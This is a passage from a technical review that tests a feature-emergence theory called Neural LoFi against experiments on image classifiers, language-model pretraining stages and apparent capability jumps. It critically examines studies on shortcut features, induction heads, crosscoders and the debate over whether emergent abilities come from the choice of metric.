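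Sorting the thresholds also hides the fact that the formula can give a weaker feature a lower threshold than the stronger one found before it. Suppose the residual eigenvalues are 0.2, 0.1 and many tiny ones that add up to 0.7. The first feature is the direction with variance 0.2 and has a label correlation of 0.02, so its threshold is about 430 images. Removing it leaves 0.1 as the largest eigenvalue. If the next feature has a label correlation of 0.015, its threshold is about 330 images, but this is calculated as if the algorithm had already found and removed the first feature. Dandi and colleagues acknowledge that the order can switch in this way but leave out the correction.

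The experiment does not isolate the role of the residual space either. If the noise floor were the same for every feature, the thresholds would be proportional to 1/ρ², and the features would emerge in order of label correlation. The full formula would have to fit the curves better than this simpler rule to show that removing earlier features matters.

The experiment involves no gradient descent. It tests whether a formula predicts how the eigenvectors of a matrix settle as the sample grows, so the order concerns the amount of data rather than training time. The formula also uses label correlations and eigenvalues estimated from the full dataset, so the thresholds are calculated retrospectively.

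### How many features to keep

On the same animal-versus-vehicle task, keeping as many eigenvectors as possible at each layer often gave a higher test error than keeping a moderate number. The best number stayed the same or increased as the training set grew from 5,000 to 50,000 images.

This happens because the noise floor falls as 1/√n with sample size n, so more of the weaker features exceed it in a larger sample. An eigenvector below the floor mostly reflects chance variation in the sample, and keeping it gives the final predictor more noise to fit. If label correlations fell in proportion to 1/k, where k is a feature's rank, four times as many images would double the number of features worth keeping.

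However, this pattern is weak evidence for Neural LoFi in particular. Any method that limits how many directions it keeps must balance missing signal against fitting noise, and more data usually favours keeping more. In a version with one filtered layer, the best number of directions also rose when Dandi and colleagues widened the layer and kept the sample size fixed. A stricter test would compare the best number with the number of features whose predicted thresholds lie below the sample size.

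The experiments show that the selected directions are useful. Neural LoFi had a lower test error than both ridge regression on the pixels and a network of the same depth with fixed random features. It had two extra settings to tune, the numbers of features kept in the first two layers, which Dandi and colleagues chose by grid search.

### Comparison with gradient descent

To compare Neural LoFi with ordinary training, Dandi and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers, each 1,000 units wide, on 50,000 images. For each layer, they took the eight input directions that its weights amplify most and computed each direction's value on 10,000 test images. They measured how much of the resulting eight functions lay in the span of Neural LoFi's features for the same layer. The score is the increase in this overlap over training, as a fraction of the largest possible increase,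 so a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

When the layers were trained one at a time, for 200 steps each, each layer's alignment rose during its own 200 steps and then stayed roughly level. The training schedule sets the timing of the rises in these staircase-shaped curves, because a layer's features cannot change once it and all the layers before it have stopped training. The rise itself is informative, since it means that gradient descent moved towards features that a separate calculation had found. The alignment score pools eight directions, so it does not show whether a layer learned them one by one.

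The clean transitions between layers disappeared when Dandi and colleagues trained all the layers together, as practitioners usually do. The experiment therefore gives little support for a layer-by-layer order in ordinary training.

Dandi and colleagues also compared the test errors of Neural LoFi and gradient descent on training sets of 100 to 50,000 images, using both fully connected and convolutional networks. With few images, or early in training, Neural LoFi matched or outperformed gradient descent. With longer training and more data, gradient descent overtook it, and did so sooner when all the layers were trained together than when they were trained separately. They used no dropout or early stopping and did not tune the learning rate for each sample size, so a stronger baseline might have overtaken Neural LoFi earlier.

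They conclude that Neural LoFi captures features equivalent to those of early-to-middle training. Similar test errors cannot establish this, because two classifiers can have the same error rate while using different features. The alignment scores are more direct evidence, though they cover only the fully connected network. Gradient descent's later advantage is consistent with the theory's limits, because a single pass through the layers cannot revise an early layer in response to what a later one has learned.

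### Edges, colours and faces

Neural LoFi's first convolutional filters resemble the first-layer filters of networks trained by gradient descent. The leading one responds to colour, and later ones respond to local contrast and edges. Dandi and colleagues count this as evidence that label correlations explain part of early visual learning.

A simple calculation suggests that the labels may contribute little to these filters. Animals make up 60% of CIFAR-10 and vehicles 40%. If the labels are +1 and −1 before centering, the label-weighted operator on image patches equals

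C = 0.48 (S_animals − S_vehicles)

where each S is the average of the outer product of a patch with itself within one class. Shifting an image by a pixel hardly changes the statistics of its patches, so both matrices have roughly wave-like eigenvectors, for the same reason that waves are eigenfunctions on the circle. Their difference then has wave-like eigenvectors as well, and within a 3 by 3 patch such waves look like edge and contrast detectors. Almost any division of the images into two classes would probably give similar filters. The labels would still determine which filters rank highest.

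Deeper layers depend more visibly on the task. In one example, a feature that acts as a general edge detector at the first layer responds only to more specific patterns after several layers. Dandi and colleagues also ran the algorithm on CelebA, a large set of celebrity face photographs, with two different labels. When the label was "high cheekbones", the important pixels concentrated around the cheekbones in deeper layers, and the chin lost its importance. When the label was "smiling", the mouth and jaw remained important throughout.

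These maps show that the label affects which features the algorithm keeps, an effect it could not have with a fixed kernel. The maps come from one random seed and describe an order in depth rather than in data or training time. Each map has its own brightness scale, so we cannot compare absolute importance across layers.

### Simple features first

In its first layer, Neural LoFi uses only the mean and second-order statistics of each class. Given enough data, it would find the same first-layer features if the photographs were replaced with random Gaussian images that had the same class means and covariances. Shape information that these statistics miss can enter only in later layers, after a nonlinear function has transformed the features. The theory therefore predicts that networks fit simple image statistics first.

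Karkada and colleagues' polynomial experiments agree with Narovlansky and Hanin's calculation of the early linear phase, but neither shows the order in which a network learns the features of real objects.

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied the order in which a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, learns features during 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They learned a dictionary of directions that reconstructs the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. This gave them 10,000 features, about five times the number of units in that layer.

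They then measured how much computation each feature requires. At each layer, they tested how well a linear readout could predict the feature's value, and defined complexity as 1 minus the average of these scores. For example, with ten layers and a score of 1 for perfect prediction, a feature that is perfectly readable at every layer would have a complexity of 0, and one that is readable only at the last would have a complexity of 0.9. Simple features included detectors for grass, sky, lines and blurred backgrounds. Complex features included ears, curved shapes and structured objects.

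Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. This order appeared over training time in a full-sized network whose layers all trained together, a case the Neural LoFi experiments do not cover. But it does not specifically support the theory's mechanism, because any theory in which later layers build on earlier ones would predict much the same order. Complexity here also depends on the layer at which a feature becomes readable, while Neural LoFi ranks features by their label correlation at a fixed kernel norm. The gradual emergence shows no sign of separate thresholds, although averaging over thousands of features could hide them.

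Fel and colleagues also found that the most important features became readable at earlier layers as training went on. A network may first compute a feature using many layers and later compute it using fewer. Neural LoFi passes through the layers only once, so it has no such process.

### Why shortcuts come early

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A network can classify most of the training images by their backgrounds, but only half of the backgrounds in the test set match the bird.

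Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel to explain why networks tend to learn shortcut features. Their proofs assume a network without activation functions and data in Gaussian clusters. If the cluster means are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue along each mean is the average variance within clusters plus the product of the cluster's share of the data and the squared length of its mean.

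Suppose four clusters have means of length 1 and a variance of 0.1 in every direction. Two clusters with the usual backgrounds each hold 45% of the images, and two with unusual backgrounds each hold 5%. The eigenvalues are 0.55 along the means of the common clusters and 0.15 along those of the rare ones, so the network learns the common directions 3.7 times as fast.

The imbalance also persists after training. The best linear function reaches 82% of the correct value at the centre of a common cluster, but only 33% at the centre of a rare one. If the variance within clusters were 0.001, these figures would be 99.8% and 98%. An early shortcut can therefore remain after training, and the spread of the images within each cluster affects how much of it remains.

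Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair. They measured the "availability" of a labelling, meaning how closely it aligns with the leading eigenvectors of the network's tangent kernel on 500 training images. The shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones.

The researchers chose the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's predictions, so these labels unsurprisingly matched the predictions better. The availability result is not circular in this way, but a tangent kernel tends to align with whatever the network is learning, so the shortcut's availability could be high partly because the network had learned it. A more controlled experiment used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut. Enlarging the patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels increased the shortcut's availability.

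Shortcuts are a useful case for Neural LoFi because label correlation alone would favour the true feature. If a background matches the bird in 95% of the images, and we write both as +1 or −1, the background's correlation with the label is 0.9 and the bird's is 1. If a network learns the background first, something besides label correlation must affect the order, such as how easily the network can compute each feature. Neural LoFi accounts for this through the kernel norm, so it can rank the background first, but a fixed kernel can do so too.

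### When learned features do not help

Nam and colleagues created an extreme shortcut by writing the correct label into the first ten pixels of each training image of a handwritten digit. In the test images, these pixels held random labels. They found that a network trained in full relied on the added pixels and generalized poorly, while a network with only its last layer trained used more of the image and generalized better. Neural LoFi would also favour the added pixels. Its thresholds measure how reliably a feature predicts labels drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so a feature can cross its threshold even if it doesn't predict labels in other data.

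Networks can also form features when the labels carry no information about the images. Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with completely shuffled labels, and its last layer still concentrated on about ten features, as it did with the true labels. Göring and colleagues likewise could not tell from how a ResNet's output used its last-layer features whether the labels were true or shuffled. In Neural LoFi, no feature should emerge from shuffled labels, because every label correlation is zero in the population. The theory identifies when a feature reflects a real signal, but gradient descent can also build features that fit the noise in its training set.

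It is hard to tell from a network's overall behaviour at what point useful features emerge. On CIFAR-10, Nam and colleagues found that the error of a ResNet-18 began to fall faster at about 1,000 images, roughly where the network also began to concentrate on fewer features, whereas Göring and colleagues' wide residual network performed like its fixed kernel until about 10,000 images. The two studies used different networks and compared them with different kernels, so neither number is a property of the dataset, and neither can be tied to the appearance of a particular feature.

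Nam and colleagues came closer to measuring individual features by tracking the last layer of a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100. Features with larger eigenvalues aligned with the correct labels faster. This fits the idea that a changing spectrum sets the order of learning, but the direction of cause is unclear because training may also increase a feature's eigenvalue once the feature becomes useful. Under an earlier theory called silent alignment, features align with the task before they grow.

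## What language models learn first during pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, so that others can test what the model had learned by each point. Several of the studies below use Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, or 300 billion in all.

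Checkpoints record the order in which a model learns during training, but most of the text at each step is new to the model, so later checkpoints have also been trained on more data. By step 1,000, the model has been trained on about 2 billion tokens. There is much better evidence that these models learn in stages, and that the stages come in the same order in different models, than that a residual spectrum explains that order.

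### Word statistics, then copying from context

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, to the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens. Early in training, both models' predictions matched these frequencies, and their loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using only those frequencies.

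Copying comes later. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". It finds "Lovelace" using the output of a previous-token head, which sits in an earlier layer and tags each token with the one before it. The induction head cannot work without these tags, so it depends on the previous-token head in the strict sense used earlier.

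Chen and colleagues reported a similar dependence in masked language models, which learn to fill in blanked-out words. These models formed internal structure related to grammar before they gained the grammatical skills that relied on it, and their loss dropped suddenly.

Both findings started from a skill the researchers had chosen in advance. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead looked for stages in the geometry of the loss. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how quickly the volume of weights with a loss below ε shrinks as ε decreases. If a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², these weights fill a disc of area πε. If the loss is x² alone, y has no effect, and within a fixed range of y the weights fill a strip whose area shrinks only as √ε. The coefficient is the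 exponent of ε, so it is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. A lower coefficient means there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss.

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the estimated coefficient temporarily stopped changing. In the first stage, the model learned which tokens follow which, and in the second, it learned common longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages.

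The boundaries depend on the measure, though. In a companion experiment on linear regression, the learning coefficient showed clear boundaries, but statistics of the loss's curvature did not. Hoogland and colleagues also looked for pauses on a logarithmic time axis, where even simple exponential decays look like separate drops.

The theory behind the method also has a data threshold. In Bayesian inference with n examples, a more complex solution overtakes a simpler one when n times its advantage in loss exceeds log n times the difference in learning coefficients. With an advantage of 0.01 and a difference of 10, this happens at about 9,100 examples. As in Neural LoFi, a more useful feature needs less data and a more complex one needs more, even though this theory has no label-weighted operator or residual space. The existence of stages is therefore not evidence for one theory over the other.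 Hoogland and colleagues observed stages over training time, and they say the connection between Bayesian inference and ordinary training is still not understood.

### Following single features with a crosscoder

If we fit a separate sparse autoencoder, the dictionary method that Yang used, to each checkpoint, we get separate dictionaries and have to guess which entries correspond. A **crosscoder** avoids this by fitting all the checkpoints together. For a token x, it approximates the activations at checkpoint t by

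a_t(x) ≈ f₁(x) d₁,t + f₂(x) d₂,t + … + b_t

The number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i responds to the token and is the same for every checkpoint, while the direction dᵢ,t and the offset b_t can vary. The crosscoder's training penalizes unnecessary features, so dᵢ,t shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where feature i is absent. Plotting the length of dᵢ,t against t shows how the feature develops during pretraining.

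Ge and colleagues applied this method to a middle layer of each of their two Pythia models, using 32 checkpoints and up to 98,304 features. To test whether length is a fair measure of a feature's presence, they trained linear classifiers to detect features in each checkpoint's activations. The classifiers' errors correlated with the lengths at −0.87 on average.

The features fell into two main groups. Some existed in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features changed direction so much that their old and new directions were nearly perpendicular. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 but none in between, so this timing is only approximate. A rotation of the whole activation space would also change every direction at once, so the change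 in direction alone does not show that the model had learned anything new.

Within the second group, features for the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a sequence starts to repeat, and features sensitive to wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. The timing fits less well, because the induction-head transition in large models is usually placed at 1–2% of training, which would be steps 1,400 to 2,900 in Pythia. The mismatch may arise because a head is different from a feature in a middle layer, and because a transition may begin long before most of the related features are strong.

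More complex features also tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time. Complexity, measured this way, accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing.

Some features formed abruptly and others over long stretches of training, so Neural LoFi's account of features crossing a threshold fits some better than others. Ge and colleagues report that most features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. But 20 of their 32 checkpoints came from before step 10,000, so a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and never disappeared would last for 21 checkpoints, or 66%.

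Features can also replace one another during training. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the model must match the verb to a distant subject, features for plural nouns came first. Three features that mark the intervening phrase or its end then each became the largest contributor in turn. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares Pythia-1B checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and describes a related change. Detectors for particular tokens faded, while detectors for grammatical categories emerged and grew stronger, even after accuracy had levelled off. Neural LoFi selects a layer's features once and keeps them, so it does not reproduce this replacement.

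### Breakthroughs beneath a smooth loss

After the early period, the loss curve is usually smooth, but the model may still be learning in stages. Averaging can hide many sharp drops, as it did for the parity subtasks and the sequential recovery of features. The same thing happens with test scores. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the overall accuracy curve on BLiMP, a test of grammar, hides substantial differences between morphology, syntax and semantics.

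Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to recover the separate drops in loss. Tracking each training example on its own is not enough, because a single example may need several skills. For example, to get the tens digit of 247 + 138, a model must add the 4 and the 3 and carry a 1 from the units. The loss on that digit mixes progress on both skills.

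Their method, POLCA, therefore also splits the loss by direction in weight space. At each checkpoint it finds the directions in which the loss curves most, leaving out those it has already collected. For each example and each direction b, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along b:

change along b ≈ (gradient along b) × (movement along b) + a correction for curvature

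Adding up these changes over training gives one curve for each combination of example and direction. Examples with similarly shaped curves form a cluster, which may correspond to a skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering examples by their ordinary loss separated the digit positions, and clustering them by the split loss also picked out the examples that required carrying. They also report interpretable clusters in an English language model.

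POLCA removes the directions it has already found before searching for more, which resembles the removal step in Neural LoFi. But it works with directions in the weights rather than functions of the input, and it orders them by checkpoint and curvature rather than by label correlation. The analyst chose to include the removal step, so the results do not show that training itself removes directions one after another.

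Their definition of a breakthrough is also loose. They place it at the point where a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if, on average over a cluster, this point falls after the overall loss has flattened. Every curve has such a point, even one that changes very gradually, so the arithmetic result is better evidence that the overall loss masks separate skills than that the model acquired each one suddenly.

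### When the output lags behind the hidden state

The point in training at which a model learns something also depends on which part of the model we examine. In its last step, a language model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product h·w of its final hidden state h and a vector w for that token. These vectors form a matrix called the readout, which is also learned during training. A score can therefore rise between two checkpoints because the hidden state changed, the readout changed, or both.

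Suppose the hidden state is (0, 1) after a plural subject and (0, −1) after a singular one, and the vector for "are" minus the vector for "is" equals (1, 0). The dot product is zero in both cases, so the model picks between the verbs at random, even though its hidden state perfectly distinguishes plural from singular subjects. If the difference changes to (1, 1), the model picks the correct verb every time with the same hidden states.

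In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found this kind of gap in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a linear classifier could tell from the hidden state, with almost perfect accuracy, whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. It stayed at chance even when they replaced the model's readout with the best one from any other intermediate checkpoint.

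A later readout did help with next-token prediction in general. Applying the readout from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats, which makes the correct token about 4.5 times as probable on geometric average. By step 512, the gain had fallen to 0.15 nats.

In three Pythia models, the readout also reorganized most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, close to the point where Ge and colleagues saw directions turn in the middle layers. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model from a different family, the largest changes came at 1–3% of the first training phase, but they were not clearly distinguishable from what chance alignment of the measures would produce.

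To test whether it matters how fast the readout learns, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters, changing only the readout's learning rate. When they raised it from a quarter of the usual rate to four times the usual rate, the median step at which readout features peaked fell from 128 to 32. The gap between what the hidden state contained and what the model could express also closed sooner. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. They ran each setting once, at a single model size, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

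Neural LoFi predicts when a layer's representation contains a feature, so training a classifier on the hidden state is a more direct test than checking the model's answers. But a classifier can overstate what the model has learned, because it uses labels to find a direction that the rest of the network may not use.

The crosscoder that He and colleagues fitted to the readout's weights, rather than to activations, shows how much a feature's history can depend on the choice of checkpoints. With checkpoints from the start of training, 24% of the readout features in Pythia-1B peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Nearly all the features in Pythia-6.9B persisted, while most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late.

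### Whether different models learn skills in the same order

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the order of learning across ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models came from Pythia, two generations of OLMo, and LLM360, whose Amber and Crystal models were trained on very different mixtures of prose and code. They tested each model at about 20 checkpoints on 91 tasks. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital, and the other 38 combined simple steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

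A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy reached 80%. Models learned copying and simple pronoun resolution first, then changing letters to upper or lower case, then plurals and verb forms, and then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The rank correlation between two models' orders is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Over all 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, so the order stayed similar despite a large change in the training text.

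This agreement depends heavily on the definition of learning. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair of models it was only 0.08. They argue that a weak model can reach 80% of its own best score without being able to do the task.

The treatment of tasks that a model never learned may also contribute. With a fixed threshold, Liu and colleagues tie all such tasks for last place. If two models fail to learn the same 50 of 100 tasks and learn the other 50 in unrelated orders, the rank correlation is still 0.86, because the same tasks are in last place for both. If they fail to learn the same 30 tasks and learn the other 70 in unrelated orders, it is 0.65. The relative definition removes this source of agreement because it gives every task a date. The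 correlations therefore show that the same tasks are hard for different models, but they may exaggerate how similar the order of the learned tasks is. Comparing only the tasks that both models learned would show whether they do.

Liu and colleagues cite independent support for some regularity in the order of learning. Van der Wal and colleagues released 50 additional Pythia runs and found consistent learning phases across random seeds and model sizes, though these phases are less detailed than an ordering of 91 individual tasks.

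Liu and colleagues also asked whether models learn a chain after its parts. Of the 76 cases they counted, the chain came after both parts in 54, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3. If the order were random, the chain would come last a third of the time, so the tendency is real. But it does not establish that the model builds the chain from skills it already has. A model that performs each of two steps correctly 85% of the time, independently, gets both right 72% of the time. It therefore passes the 80% threshold on the parts and fails it on the chain, even if it is learning all three at once.

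The studies also cover different parts of training. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per run, spaced on average 15 billion or more tokens apart, while Pythia's turning point comes after about 2 billion tokens. The order they found is therefore mostly that of later skills.

A stable learning order is consistent with Neural LoFi, in which statistics of the data determine what a layer learns first. It is equally consistent with a fixed kernel, and it also fits the simpler idea that models first learn whatever appears most often. None of these experiments varied how often the training text required a skill while keeping the skill's difficulty the same.

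### A threshold for correlations in text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest link between language models and a signal that rises above noise. The researchers trained a separate model for each amount of data, with enough capacity and computing time that data was the main limit. Their results therefore concern the order in which models learn features as the amount of data grows, which checkpoints of a single run cannot isolate.

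The theory starts from two statistics. The first is how strongly tokens n places apart are related. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, we compare how often they occur at that distance with how often they would if they were unrelated. This gives a covariance matrix, C(n), whose largest singular value measures the strongest relation. This value falls with distance roughly as n^(−β).

The second statistic is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token remains once we know the previous n tokens. It falls towards a floor as n grows, and the part above the floor shrinks roughly as n^(−γ).

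In a sample of P tokens, the entries of C(n) have sampling errors of order 1/√P. A relation at distance n becomes detectable when n^(−β) exceeds this noise, which requires

P > n^(2β), up to a constant

Solving for n gives the longest distance the model can use, about P^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining error comes from the context beyond it. Putting the distance into the formula for the entropy gives

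loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns follow from their values.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Data needed to double the usable distance | Fall in loss above the floor with 10 times the data |
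|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 3.4 times | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 3.7 times | 28% |

The loss of GPT-2-style transformers fell at close to the predicted rates. The estimated exponents agreed with the prediction, within their uncertainty, for fits to up to 10 of the first 12 data points on TinyStories and for all 8 on WikiText.

In a second test, Cagnetta and colleagues examined each context length separately. They plotted the loss given n previous tokens against P, then divided P by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ. If every distance has its own threshold of the predicted size, all the rescaled curves should coincide, and they approximately did. This is less likely to happen by chance than a single matching slope. They also checked, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, that the error within the usable distance falls faster than the total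 loss, as the theory assumes.

The prediction has no parameters fitted to the learning curve, but one of its inputs, γ, comes from trained models. There are too many possible contexts of 20 tokens to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of the models they had trained on the most data. Models of several architectures gave consistent values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text. For WikiText, where the correlations follow two power laws, they used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens, because the usable distances in their experiments fell in that range. The tests therefore cover distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current language models can read contexts of over 100,000 tokens.

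The threshold has the same form as the one for features of unequal strength in the section on solvable models, with distance replacing rank and β replacing γ.

The theory otherwise differs from Neural LoFi. Cagnetta and colleagues measure correlations between tokens in the raw text, not between labels and a layer's features. Their noise level depends on sample size and stays the same after the model has learned to use shorter distances, so the theory has no residual space. It also predicts how far back in the text a model can use context, but doesn't identify the features the model uses to do so. They expect shallow networks and fixed kernels to learn too slowly within that distance, so the theory assumes that the model can learn features but doesn't explain how.

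### Measuring a residual spectrum in a transformer

None of the studies above measures the residual eigenfunctions of a transformer layer or calculates an emergence threshold as Neural LoFi defines it. Dandi and colleagues developed their theory for fully connected and convolutional networks and left attention to future work. Attention is difficult to fit into the theory because it combines representations from different positions in a way that changes as the model learns.

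The crosscoder results cannot fill this gap. A crosscoder finds directions that reconstruct activations. It does not use labels, and it does not order the directions by their correlation with labels. In Pythia-160M, its 98,304 directions share a space of 768 dimensions, so they overlap heavily, and removing one would also remove parts of many others.

A direct test could start with a single contrast, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. One would compute the label-weighted operator for this contrast at a given layer, estimate the feature's label correlation and the residual effective dimension, and predict how much text a model needs to learn the feature. One would then train separate models on different amounts of text, as Cagnetta and colleagues did, and use a classifier on the hidden states, as He and colleagues did, to find the amount at which the feature appears. As with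 the image experiments, the prediction would also have to be more accurate than one that assumes a constant noise floor to show that the residual space matters.

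## Whether the theory can forecast capability jumps

A capability jump is a sudden rise in a model's measured performance on a task as its training data, training time or size grows. Neural LoFi more narrowly predicts how much data a layer needs before it can pick out a feature. Forecasting a test score from this threshold takes several more steps, most of which the theory does not cover.

### From a feature to a test score

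Suppose a feature becomes detectable at n examples. Its emergence affects a test score only if the test depends on that feature. The threshold n depends on how the feature correlates with the training labels, which for a language model are the next tokens. A feature that helps predict those tokens may be useless for the test.

The task may also need other features. If it needs three, with thresholds of 1, 2 and 8 million examples, a model cannot do the task before it has seen 8 million. Later layers must then learn to turn the features into an answer, which can take longer still. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, the hidden state distinguished singular from plural subjects while the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

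Finally, the scoring can turn gradual progress into a jump. Suppose a task takes ten independent steps and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time passes 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it passes 60% of the time. Equal gains in per-step reliability raise the pass rate by increasing amounts: going from 80% to 85% adds 9 percentage points, from 85% to 90% adds 15, and from 90% to 95% adds 25.

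The calculation depends on the steps being independent. If a model gets all ten steps right on 80% of its attempts and none right on the others, its reliability per step and its score are both 80%. Forecasting the score therefore requires knowing how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

A score can jump even if no feature emerges suddenly. Features can also emerge without changing the score. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that a model gradually learned internal features before it suddenly mastered the whole task. This was not grokking, because the model saw each example only once and at first performed poorly on the training data too.

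### Whether the jumps are real

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Its main examples came from models that received a few solved problems in the prompt. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations, and LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. The training compute at which the ability appeared thus differed about fivefold between the two model families, and Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed.

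They also describe a failed prediction. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one solved example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times as much computation, later beat chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the choice of metric creates most such jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the metric demands L correct tokens in a row, the score is roughly p^L, as in the ten-step calculation. A smooth rise in p then looks like a jump, which appears sharper for longer answers.

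"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent capability jumps come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When exact-match accuracy was replaced with the number of wrong tokens, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance, so some apparent zeros came from tests too small to detect rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The paper also produced jumps in networks trained on images by choosing a sharp enough metric.

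Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six emergent tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answer improved at sizes where the usual score was still flat. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which the score would start to rise.

Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, tested them throughout training, and plotted their scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight of 12 tasks, the scores improved from the start. On the other four (two multiple-choice examinations and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese), they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For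 the examinations, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer also began to rise at about that loss.

One continuous metric, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. For each question, it adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that knows none of the answers averages 1.5 if it picks one of four options at random with full confidence, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. A smooth Brier curve can therefore reflect better-calibrated guessing. This also weakens the evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under this metric.

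Random seeds complicate the dispute further. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers from different random seeds at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. All single-layer models failed. At many larger sizes, the scores formed two clusters, successes and failures. As the models grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any digit.

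Suppose a typical scaling plot covers five model sizes, whose chances of success are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success. The switch can fall between any two neighbouring sizes, even though the chance of success rises by the same amount at each step.

In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some still failed, while others scored 25%, the score expected from guessing, or higher. Above 20%, all the copies scored about 25% or higher. The copies shared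 most of their pretrained weights, so fully independent runs might vary more.

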